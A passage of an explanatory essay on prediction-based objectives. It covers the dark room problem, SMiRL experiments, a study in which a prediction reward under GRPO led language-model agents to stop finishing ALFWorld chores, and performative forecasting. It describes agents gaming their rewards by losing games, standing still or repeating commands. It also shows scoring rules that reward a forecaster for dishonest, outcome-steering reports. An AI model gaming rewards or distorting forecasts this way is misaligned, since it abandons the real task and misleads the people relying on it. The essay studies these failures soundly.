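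A designer can give an agent a fixed expectation of a charged battery or a tidy kitchen. If the agent may not revise that expectation and must act to fulfil it, the expectation works as a goal. It gets the agent out of the dark room by adding a preference to the prediction score. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws the same distinction within free-energy theory. Minimizing free energy gives the agent beliefs that fit the world, and if the agent has built-in preferences, it also leads the agent to act to get the sensations it prefers. A bare accuracy score corresponds to the case without preferences.

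### Does looking further ahead help?

The other reply, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, appeals to long-run prediction error instead of optimism. Leaving the room increases error for a while, but the agent learns things that reduce its error later, so an agent that minimizes long-run error should be curious now. Seth and colleagues formalize this as expected free energy, which covers whole sequences of future observations and actions. It includes a term for information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, so minimizing it favours actions that are likely to change the agent's beliefs. They stress that this term follows from the mathematics and was not added ad hoc. They concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

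Sun and Firestone complain that the reply never specifies how long the long run is. They also doubt that learning explains why a terminally ill patient takes a long-awaited trip, since the patient will have little time to use better predictions.

If an artificial agent can stay in the dark room forever, its loss there soon approaches zero, and learning elsewhere cannot improve on that. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent already plans far ahead, and it still blocks its own view of the world. A longer horizon gives the agent a reason to study the world only if it cannot count on its inputs staying predictable, for instance because something will eventually force it out of the room. Otherwise, it needs an information-gain term to make it explore, and an objective that scores only accuracy does not contain one.

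A year before this exchange, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) offered a different diagnosis in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. Using a simulated agent built on active inference, the part of Friston's theory that explains action, they concluded that the paradox arises mainly from the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. This may be a good defense of a theory of animals, because an animal's model can be useful without being accurate. But it does not help a designer whose objective scores accuracy, because it amounts to giving up accuracy as the aim.

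The dispute continues, partly because it involves several questions. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark room problem as a cluster of related concerns. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to about what to write into an objective. The defenders who explain why an agent would leave the room rely on fixed expectations or a reward for information, and a plain prediction score includes neither.

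### SMiRL, an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise

So far the evidence has consisted of arguments and thought experiments. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to seek predictable situations and found that many of them learned useful skills. They reasoned that in the real world, weather, decay and other agents usually keep disturbing things, so an agent has to act to keep its situation predictable. For example, a robot that builds a shelter has unfamiliar experiences while building, but once the shelter is up, it sees far less variety than it would outside.

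SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Each episode, which is one run of a game or task, goes as follows.

1. The agent starts with an almost empty record of the states it has seen in this episode.
2. The program fits a simple density model *p* to the record. The model gives a probability to every possible state, based on how often similar states have occurred so far.
3. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state *s*.
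4. The agent receives the reward log *p*(*s*), which is high if the new state is familiar and low if it is unusual.
5. The program adds *s* to the record, refits the model, and returns to step 3.
6. When the episode ends, the program clears the record, and training updates the agent's policy.

The policy receives the model's current parameters and the time step along with the state. It needs them because the reward for reaching a state depends on what happened earlier in the episode, and because an action can make later states less surprising by changing the model.

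In Tetris, for instance, the density model records how often each cell of the board has contained a block. If a cell has been full 90% of the time, finding it full adds log 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward, and finding it empty adds log 0.1 = −2.30. The total reward is the sum of these terms over all 40 cells of a small board. A growing pile lowers the reward because it keeps filling cells that used to be empty. An agent can avoid this by clearing rows, which keeps the pile low and the board similar to those it has already seen.

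SMiRL's reward differs from an ordinary forecasting score because the density model ignores the current state. A passenger with a timetable can predict every station on a railway line, but under SMiRL each new station would still count as surprising. A fixed formula fits the model, so the agent can't increase its reward by building a better one and has to change what it sees. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms for deployed models, SMiRL rewards steering and leaves almost no room for learning to forecast better, which makes it a good test of what steering alone can produce.

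### What SMiRL agents learned

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost, although it had no access to the game's reward. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise may be a better training signal, since it gives feedback at every step instead of only when the player loses. Two curiosity-driven agents, which earned reward for surprising states, made ever more varied patterns of blocks and got worse at the game.

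In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. An exploding fireball changes the image on the screen a great deal, and the SMiRL agent learned to dodge them. The curiosity-driven agents again got worse as training went on.

The third group of tests used a simulated two-legged robot. In one test, the robot started at the edge of a cliff, moving towards the drop at 1 metre per second. In another, it stood on a platform that moved backwards at the same speed. In the last, it balanced on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. Across 12 training runs of each test, SMiRL reduced the number of falls. At the cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground. On the moving platform, it learned to jump forward, but it did not learn to walk well until the researchers added a reward for novelty. Robots driven only by curiosity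 jumped off the cliff, because falling produces many different poses.

Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because they become disordered when left alone. They measured the disorder by estimating the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The table gives averages over three runs. Entropy can be negative for a continuous quantity, though not for a discrete one.

| Game | Random actions | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL |
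|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom (TakeCover) | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, an agent that acts at random sees about as much disorder as one that looks for it, because the games themselves produce plenty, so SMiRL has a lot to remove. In the Atari game Berzerk, random play is already nearly as orderly as SMiRL's, and finding anything new takes effort. In River Raid, SMiRL did not reduce the entropy at all. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games because those games produce little disorder on their own.

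The researchers also used built-in expectations to guide the agent. When they placed pictures of a desired Tetris board in its record before play began, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. Filling the record with eight recordings of walking helped a robot learn to walk sooner and with fewer falls. This is close to what Friston proposed for animals, but here an engineer has to choose the examples and so decides what the agent will aim for.

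Another test, in a game called HauntedHouse, bears on whether minimizing surprise can make an agent explore. Enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room, and the doors on the way are in different places each time. Looking for the doors increases surprise at first but greatly reduces it later. With SMiRL's reward alone, the agent did not explore enough to reach the safe room. After the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors. So the long-run argument of Seth and colleagues can hold in a world where staying put leads to more surprise, but an agent may still need a separate reason to explore before it learns that exploring reduces surprise later.

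### Butterflies and a maze

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built two small worlds that separate the good and bad effects of avoiding surprise. In Butterflies, the agent shares a map with butterflies that move at random and that it can catch. Maze contains walls and a goal, and nothing moves except the agent. The researchers trained one agent with SMiRL's reward, log *p*(*s*), and another with the same reward multiplied by −1, so that it sought surprise. Neither agent received any reward for catching butterflies or reaching the goal.

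| | Butterflies | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise-minimizing agent | Catches butterflies | Stands still |
| Surprise-maximizing agent | Avoids catching them | Explores and reaches the goal |

The agent's best strategy depends on where the variety comes from. The density model keeps a separate frequency for each kind of object in each cell. A butterfly that is equally likely to be in any of the larger map's 1,024 cells contributes about 11 bits of surprise at every step, and almost none once the agent has caught it. The agent adds some surprise by moving, but it can make up for this by catching enough butterflies. In the maze, the agent's own movement is the only source of variety, so it does best by staying still.

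Catching butterflies in the Butterflies experiment is stronger evidence of skill on the 32-by-32 map than on the 10-by-10 map. On the smaller map, an agent that moves at random also catches most of the butterflies by bumping into them. On the larger map, a random agent catches few, but an adaptive agent, which can switch between seeking and avoiding surprise, settled on avoiding it and caught more than half.

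The surprise-maximizing agent's success in the maze was as much luck as the other agent's success with butterflies. It was rewarded for seeing many different states, so it explored widely and came across the goal without looking for it. In both worlds, the designers got the behaviour they wanted only because it was also the behaviour that changed the agent's surprise the most.

### When quiet inputs require skill

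Lowering the variety of inputs can produce skill only if the inputs become disordered when the agent does nothing. A Tetris board fills up and a robot on a pedestal gets knocked over, while an empty maze stays as it is. The agent must also be able to reduce the disorder. In the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a road full of traffic that keeps coming whatever the player does. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimizing agent scored zero there, presumably because the only movement it could prevent was its own.

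The orderly outcome also has to resemble the one the designers want. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, Hugessen and colleagues found that an agent trained on the game's own score experienced about as much entropy as an agent that acted at random. Playing well did not make these games more orderly, so a reward for order could not teach an agent to do it. The choice of observations matters too, as it did for the camera robots. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding one type can strongly change what a surprise-minimizing agent does.

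Even when all this holds, the agent will learn the skill only if it has no easier way to make its inputs predictable. SMiRL's own training provides the clearest evidence. In Doom, the agent at first learned to end each episode as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting scene. SMiRL had to turn on "god mode", a setting that makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, the agent learned to lose quickly by stacking its pieces in a single tower, since a short game with one tower contains little variety. SMiRL then changed the rules so that losing cleared the board but did not end the episode or erase the record. After that, the agent could keep its surprise low only by clearing rows.

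The games contained dark rooms, situations in which an agent could keep its inputs predictable without playing well, and the agents found them. The agents became skilful after the researchers removed these options, which required knowing what they were. Identifying them is much easier in Tetris than in an open-ended environment, where an agent might switch off a sensor, face a wall or declare its task finished. A household simulation such as ALFWorld is harder still for this kind of reward, because its drawers and cupboards stay as they are until the agent opens them, so the agent can keep its inputs predictable by doing nothing.

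## Rewarding language-model agents for predicting their next observation

Wang trained language models to do household chores in ALFWorld and also rewarded them for predicting their next observation. The models learned to predict perfectly but stopped finishing the chores.

### Why developers add the reward

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes a command such as "go to countertop 1", and reads the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes many such agents as largely reactive, meaning that they choose actions from what they currently see without modelling the results. An agent that could foresee the results of its actions should plan better. Rewarding it for predicting its next observation also gives it feedback at every step of an attempt, which in ALFWorld can last 50 steps.

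Wang designed the reward to be small and apparently safe. At each step *t*, a program gives the agent's prediction a score Φₜ between 0 and 1. The agent then receives

*r*ₜ = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.

If the score goes from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.0, the agent earns 0.04 and then 0.03. These rewards add up to λ times the difference between the last score and the first, so the total for an attempt cannot exceed 0.1, while finishing the chore earns 10.

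In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding rewards of this form does not change which policy is best, as long as the score depends only on the state of the world. Their theorem does not apply here because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions. The main problem, however, came from how the training method handles small rewards.

### How GRPO amplifies a small reward

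Wang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for training language models. GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task.

1. The model attempts the task several times. Wang's main runs used groups of four.
2. The training code computes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. It subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
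4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two attempts both fail, and their prediction rewards are 0.01 and 0.03. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the developer makes the rewards ten times smaller, they become 0.001 and 0.003. The standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, and the advantages are still −1 and +1. In symbols, if failed attempt *i* earns λ*s*ᵢ, its advantage is

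(λ*s*ᵢ − λ*s̄*) / (λσₛ) = (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / σₛ,

where *s̄* and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the *s*ᵢ. The coefficient λ cancels, so lowering it does not help.

A single success changes this. If one of four attempts earns 10 points, the standard deviation is about 4.3, and a gap of 0.02 between the rewards of two failed attempts becomes about 0.005 in their advantages. The prediction reward therefore has a negligible effect when any attempt in a group succeeds, but it determines the advantages when every attempt fails, as may happen in most groups early in training.

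Wang's software made the amplification stronger by comparing rewards for individual steps instead of whole attempts. Four attempts of 50 steps each produce 200 rewards. The largest possible advantage among *n* values is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The cap on an attempt's total prediction reward didn't prevent this, because the code never used the total.

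Wang tested whether the coefficient matters by training models with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages reached 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. λ cancels exactly only if nothing else varies within the group, and here a penalty of 0.1 for invalid commands also varied. But the ordinary runs had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone cannot explain the failure.

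### Perfect predictions and unfinished chores

Wang's study lists 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished. They use Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The table compares runs with the prediction reward to otherwise similar runs without it. The last two columns give success in a final test of 140 games.

| Model | Highest success during training | First update with no successes | Final success with the reward | Final success without it |
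|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.8% | 30 | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% | 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 65 | 0.0% | 45.0% |

At the end of each run with the prediction reward, prediction accuracy was 1.0, task success was at or near zero, and every attempt lasted the full 50 steps. The two larger models had improved at first, which could have misled a developer who stopped watching after 25 updates.

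Wang replayed 12 attempts by the collapsed 1.7B model and 12 by a healthy model of the same size. The collapsed model visited an average of 1.25 places per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. But only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so it looked better on the usual surface measures.

The collapse reinforces itself. When most attempts fail, training favours the more predictable ones. The agent then keeps to familiar places and fails more often, which further increases the influence of prediction on training. In one run with groups of eight attempts, the share of groups in which all eight failed rose from a little over half to 100%. In the healthy runs, it fell to about 25%.

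Wang had predicted that weaker models would collapse sooner, but the 8B model collapsed before the 4B model. Wang's revised explanation is that a stronger model learns everything faster, including how to be predictable. Larger groups did not reliably delay collapse. With groups of 4, 8 and 16, success first reached zero after 85, 135 and 80 updates, respectively.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

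Wang then changed one part of the 4B setup at a time. The "late training" column averages six checks of 32 games each, and the last column again gives results from the 140-game test.

| Training setup | Late training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, division by spread | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
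| Prediction reward, no division by spread | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division by spread | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing any one of the prediction reward, the division or the all-failed groups prevented the collapse. Dropping the all-failed groups was a cruder fix than removing the division because it discarded 23% to 77% of the training data at each update.

In the last two rows, which leave out the division, the prediction reward made little difference to how well the agent did. The rewarded agent seemed to settle on its policy about 20 updates sooner, but that comes from a single run.

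Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Late success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never got stuck at zero. So amplified noise is harmful, but the full collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can raise by changing its behaviour. A reward given only for increases in accuracy meets both conditions, yet it lowered late success to 28.1% without a collapse, so the two together are not always enough.

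Results from other training methods fit this explanation. GiGPO, which also compares actions taken in the same state but still divides by the group's spread, collapsed. Three methods that do not divide by a group's spread trained without collapsing. Two of them, RLOO and REINFORCE++, had matched runs without the prediction reward, and both did slightly worse with it. RLOO scored 40.6% with the reward and 44.8% without it, and REINFORCE++ scored 48.4% with it and 55.2% without it.

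In WebShop, a simulated online store, the prediction reward cut late success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a version with 1,000 products, and from 29.2% to 0.5% in one with over a million. WebShop gives partial credit, so there are no groups in which every attempt scores exactly zero. But the scores within a group can still be so close that attempts differ mainly in their prediction reward. Removing the division brought success in the smaller shop back to 59.4%.

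The most favourable result for a prediction reward came from a synthetic game in which the agent has to work out hidden rules. An ordinary 1.7B agent won 10.7% of the test games. An agent trained with a prediction reward and without division by the spread won 34.3% when the predicted features carried 48% of the information about the game's state. It won only 10.7% when they carried 90%, apparently because the small model could not learn to predict so much. The ordinary agent's training did include division by the spread, so some of the gain may come from dropping it.

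Frequent rewards can also take more compute than they are worth. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that scores each intermediate reasoning step by sampling continuations from it. On one model, training with this reward beat ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the sampling produced 91% of all generated text, and with equal training time the reward finished 7.8 percentage points behind. Checking a prediction against the next observation takes much less compute, so this objection is weaker for prediction rewards.

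### Recovery and early warning

None of Wang's attempts to rescue a collapsed model worked. The 1.7B model trained for 120 more updates without recovering. In a 4B run, λ declined gradually to zero, but the agent had already turned towards predictability when λ was still 0.068, and its success rate stayed at zero after the prediction reward had almost disappeared. Wang also resumed a collapsed run without the division by spread, and it had no successes in eleven checks over the next 50 updates.

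This is expected, because once every attempt fails and every prediction is right, the attempts earn almost identical rewards and training can't distinguish better ones from worse ones. Removing the reward early did prevent the collapse. When λ reached zero while the agent was still improving, the agent ended with 40.1% success.

Developers need a warning before this failure occurs, because it can be prevented but not reversed. High prediction accuracy alone does not indicate the failure, because a model can achieve it without gaming the reward. Li and colleagues, for example, report about 99% accuracy in ALFWorld for models trained to predict the next state from records of earlier attempts. Low entropy, meaning little variety in the model's outputs, is also ambiguous, because outputs become less varied as a model learns to succeed at its task.

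Wang's rule raises an alarm when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then tested the rule on 14 others. It raised an alarm before all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 updates in advance, and in one of the 11 runs that stayed healthy. Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, and Wang did not score it on the runs that collapsed later.

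### Prediction as a training loss

Developers can also train prediction through the loss instead of the reward. The training code then raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct description of the next observation. Actions earn no credit for leading to observations that are easy to predict, so the agent has no direct incentive to seek them out.

With 4B-parameter models, this worked much better than the reward. Three ALFWorld runs scored 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% in the final test, while the matching ordinary runs scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%. One possible explanation is that the agents had learned how the simulated house works.

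Wang tested that conclusion by giving the model meaningless text to learn. The table shows final success for runs with the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| Extra training text | Final success |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% |
| Correct predictions, shuffled among the wrong steps | 81.4% |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% |
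| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

The meaningless targets did as well as the correct ones or better. Extra passes over the ordinary training data did not produce a similar gain (48.6%), and neither did adding random noise to the updates (43.2% in late training). Wang concludes that learning any unfamiliar text acts as a regularizer, steadying training, and that the content of the predictions has no measurable effect. The benefit may also be easy to get without extra text. Removing the division by spread alone gave 57.9%, close to the 59.5% average for correct predictions.

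At 8B, the results became unstable. Two of three runs with correct predictions ended at zero success, one of them after reaching 71.9%. The third scored 85.0% in the final test, the best result for correct predictions at any size. A run with shuffled predictions scored 79.3%, and a run that gave correct predictions half the weight also avoided collapse. These last two runs may have avoided it by chance, so they don't establish that correct predictions at full weight cause collapse. If every run had a two-thirds chance of collapse, regardless of prediction type or weight, both would avoid it about 11% of the time.

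The gain did not carry over reliably to WebShop either. Two runs with correct predictions scored 63.0% and 46.0%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

### How much weight the study can bear

Wang, the study's only author, used one model family, one software framework and one design of prediction reward. To make so many comparisons feasible, Wang gave each ALFWorld model a quarter of the usual amount of training. Published GRPO results in ALFWorld reach roughly 73% to 83%, well above Wang's baselines, and the phase when nearly every attempt fails might take up a smaller share of a longer run.

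Wang ran many of the configurations only once. Where Wang repeated a healthy 4B configuration, the results differed by 4 to 17 points between seeds. The ranking of the healthy configurations is therefore uncertain, including the ranking of the meaningless texts.

The collapse is much better supported. It appeared in all 11 runs that kept the reward and the division by spread without any safeguard, apart from the synthetic game, where even the ordinary agent rarely succeeded. Seed differences cannot explain the larger models' drop in success from above 40% to zero. Wang registered predictions before the runs finished and reported the ones that failed, such as the order in which the models would collapse. Under the stated conditions, λ cancels algebraically for any model.

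### Designs that report gains

Other developers have rewarded language models for accurate predictions and ended up with better agents. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, a method for household and customer-service agents. In *Role-Agent*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train agents for chores, shopping and web search. In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) train an agent that mainly designs molecules.

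All three methods use GRPO or a close variant and divide by the spread of the group's rewards. They differ in whether the model chooses what it must predict and whether failed attempts can earn a prediction reward.

| Design | Does the model choose the states it must predict? | Does the reward depend on task success? | ALFWorld success without and with the design's prediction component |
|---|---|---|---|
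| Wang's reward (4B) | Yes | No | 42.9%, 0.7% |
| RWML | No | No, but the model does not act at this stage | 81.0%, 87.9% |
| Role-Agent | Yes | Yes | 88.0%, 90.9% |
| WMLLM | Yes | No, but the task score has four times the weight | 30.0%, 43.6% |

The models and training budgets differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

**RWML** removes the agent's control over what it has to predict. The model first attempts the tasks while a program records each situation, action and result. It then trains on these records by predicting, in words, what happened next, so it cannot go somewhere dull to make prediction easier. A separate model compares the meaning of the prediction with that of the real result, and the reward is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise. Each group consists of several predictions of the same result, so dividing by the spread of rewards can amplify only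 differences in how well the model predicts that result.

On its own, this training raised the ALFWorld success of a 7B model from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the model received no reward for completing chores. Ordinary training on task success then raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for a model that had skipped RWML. Human judges, who did not know which version of the model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of its ALFWorld predictions before RWML and 67% afterwards.

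RWML can still fail because of its training data, which comes from the model's own attempts. In the 7B model's data, 43.2% of actions were invalid. RWML normally drops most of the easily predicted examples, and without this filter the success rate fell to 2.9%. Leaving out the filter did not cause a large drop when the data came from scripted attempts with no invalid actions. So even if an agent cannot choose its prediction targets during training, it may already have filled the data with poor ones.

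The researchers also checked whether practice with the format explained the gain. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached just 15.1%. This is good evidence that the prediction reward mattered, but it does not contradict the placebo results in the collapse study, because those placebos taught the model unfamiliar text, which a formatting reward does not do.

RWML's results also suggest that moving prediction from the reward to the loss does not always solve the problem. When the researchers trained the same model on the same records to make the correct next state more probable, its success rate fell to 2.8%. Later training on the task raised the rate to 80.4%, no better than skipping the prediction stage. In the collapse study, by contrast, the model trained on the prediction loss and the task at the same time.

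**Role-Agent** lets the agent choose where to go but makes the prediction reward depend on success. Its main formula is

reward = task reward × (1 + prediction reward).

A failed attempt with perfect predictions earns 0 × 2 = 0, the same as a failed attempt with bad ones. When every attempt in a group fails, prediction quality therefore creates no reward differences to amplify. The design builds on GiGPO, which collapsed when Wang combined it with a prediction reward that did not depend on success. The multiplication is a plausible reason for the different outcome, although nobody has compared the two rewards in otherwise identical runs.

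The formula still gives a higher reward to the more predictable of two successful routes. If both earn 10 points for the task, prediction rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 raise their totals to 12 and 18. This could make an agent overcautious, but the agent cannot earn reward by standing still.

The measured benefit is small. A 1.5B model's success rate in ALFWorld was 90.9% with the prediction reward and 88.0% without it, and in WebShop it was 71.9% and 68.3%. Wang saw differences this large between seeds, though in a different setup. In ALFWorld the agent predicted only two or three steps ahead, and success fell to 75.6% when it had to predict ten. Role-Agent suggests that the long predictions distracted the model from planning and may have encouraged guesswork and reward hacking.

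WMLLM has neither protection in full. The agent proposes a molecule, predicts its properties, and then receives the real values from an evaluation program. Its reward is 0.8 times the molecule's score plus 0.2 times the accuracy of the prediction, so it still earns some reward for accurate predictions about a poor molecule. Three features make this incentive weaker than the incentive to stand still in ALFWorld. The molecule's score varies continuously, so a group usually contains real differences in quality. The instructions forbid evaluating the same molecule twice. Finally, an attempt receives only the reward of its best step, so a long series of accurate predictions about poor molecules earns no more than the best one.

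WMLLM found better molecules than rival methods with the same number of evaluations, but its prediction reward may have contributed little. Without training or predictions, the agent's best molecule scored 4.071 on average. Asking the agent to predict before each evaluation, still without training, raised this to 4.329. Reinforcement learning, which included the prediction reward, raised it to 4.385, but this further gain was smaller than the variation between seeds. The ALFWorld comparison also doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because the agent that scored 30.0% neither received the prediction reward nor had to make predictions. Having to think about the result before acting may account for most of the improvement.

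## Checking whether a forecast can change the outcome

Even a system that only answers questions can influence the outcome it was asked about, because people act on its answers. The system can't take actions itself, such as walking into a dark room or repeating a safe command until time runs out.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, describes a forecasting system set up to be as accurate as possible. Its forecasts affect events. For example, if it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. Several different forecasts could each come true in this way, and a prediction score favours whichever outcome is easiest to predict. The story gives "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" as its description of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever.

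*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects cases that resemble the story, some of them speculative. One of the better documented is a forecast from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. It was far too high, partly because it alarmed governments into a larger response. In another case, FBI director James Comey told Congress days before the 2016 US election that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had influenced his decision.

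The collection also describes a 2017 poll from an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica, which reported that the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by four points in Michigan. Nobody could confirm that the poll was real. The price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock, who had shared the poll, soon said he would take a "hard look" at running. The firm denied trying to move the betting market.

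These cases show that forecasts can change events, but none shows a forecaster choosing a forecast because issuing it would make it come true. A score based only on predictive accuracy would reward that choice.

Prediction markets add a cruder risk, because a bettor can profit by causing the event. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reported experts' fears that such bets could lead to disaster, though their concern is about incentives, not a known case of arson. Market prices may also sway donors, journalists and campaigns. But these people also follow polls and debates, and *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concludes that the size of the markets' own effect is unsettled.

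### Fixed points

Performative prediction is prediction where the forecast changes the outcome or the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

Let *p* be the published probability of an event, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability once people have seen the forecast. Publishing a forecast does not affect tomorrow's rain, so for rain *f*(*p*) is constant. If *f*(*p*) rises as *p* rises, higher forecasts make the event more likely, and if it falls, they make the event less likely. Influencing the outcome can be the whole purpose of a forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a condition in order to prevent that condition.

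A forecast *p* is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still correct after it has influenced the outcome. If *f* is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, because a curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. If *f* jumps, there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. A forecast above 50% then guarantees no surge, and any other forecast guarantees one, so every forecast is wrong.

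A fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, can still do harm. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon showed that if voters respond smoothly to an election forecast, a pollster can always find a forecast that comes true without changing the winner. But other forecasts may also come true and change the winner.

### The bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether proper scoring rules still reward honesty when forecasts influence outcomes. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. The probability of a run is

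*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points, and the AI could honestly publish any of them.

The table uses the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error, so higher is better. It also splits the expected squared error into two parts, the uncertainty of the outcome and the forecast's own error.

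| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Uncertainty | Forecast's own error | Expected squared error | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.844 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.892 |

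The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, although one describes a safe bank and the other a bank that will probably fail. A report of 100% scores best. It overstates the danger, which adds 0.003 to the squared error, but it also frightens enough customers to make the outcome more certain, which subtracts 0.039. A forecaster limited to low probabilities would also misstate the risk, reporting about 3% when the resulting risk is about 8%.

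An auditor could easily miss this. If the newspaper published many such forecasts, 94.6% of the runs it called certain would happen, which would look like slight overconfidence in an otherwise excellent forecaster.

### How far the best report strays from the truth

The problem extends beyond the bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest report, even when only one honest report exists. They also proved that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being both honest and strictly between 0 and 1.

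For squared error, a little calculus shows why. The expected loss from publishing *p* is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½).

The left side is the best report's error. The slope *f*′(*p*) measures the forecast's influence, which is how much the event's probability changes for each point added to the forecast. The best report is therefore honest only if it is exactly 50% or if changing it slightly would not affect the event's probability. Otherwise, when higher forecasts make the event more likely, the report is too extreme.

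For example, suppose the only honest forecast of an event is 80%, and changing the forecast moves the event's probability by a fifth as much. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then 90%, which makes the event 82% likely. Misleading readers by eight points lowers the forecaster's expected squared error only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.154.

The formula also limits the error in the report to half the largest slope, since *p* is always within ½ of ½. Weak influence therefore causes only small errors, but moderate influence can cause large ones. Suppose changing the report moves the event's probability by half as much, and the honest forecast is 51%. The report with the best expected score is then 100%, which makes the event 75.5% likely.

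Log loss allows smaller errors than squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound is about 0.22 times the slope for log loss, compared with 0.5 times for squared error. For forecasts over five outcomes, they generated 948 random linear versions of *f* and found the best report under the quadratic score for each. The Euclidean distance between the reported and resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy models, and nobody has estimated *f* for a real oracle, so the simulations show how large the errors can be but not their typical size.

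### Changing the scoring rule

With two outcomes, a designer can make the best report as accurate as desired by choosing a different proper score. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is *p*. The condition above becomes

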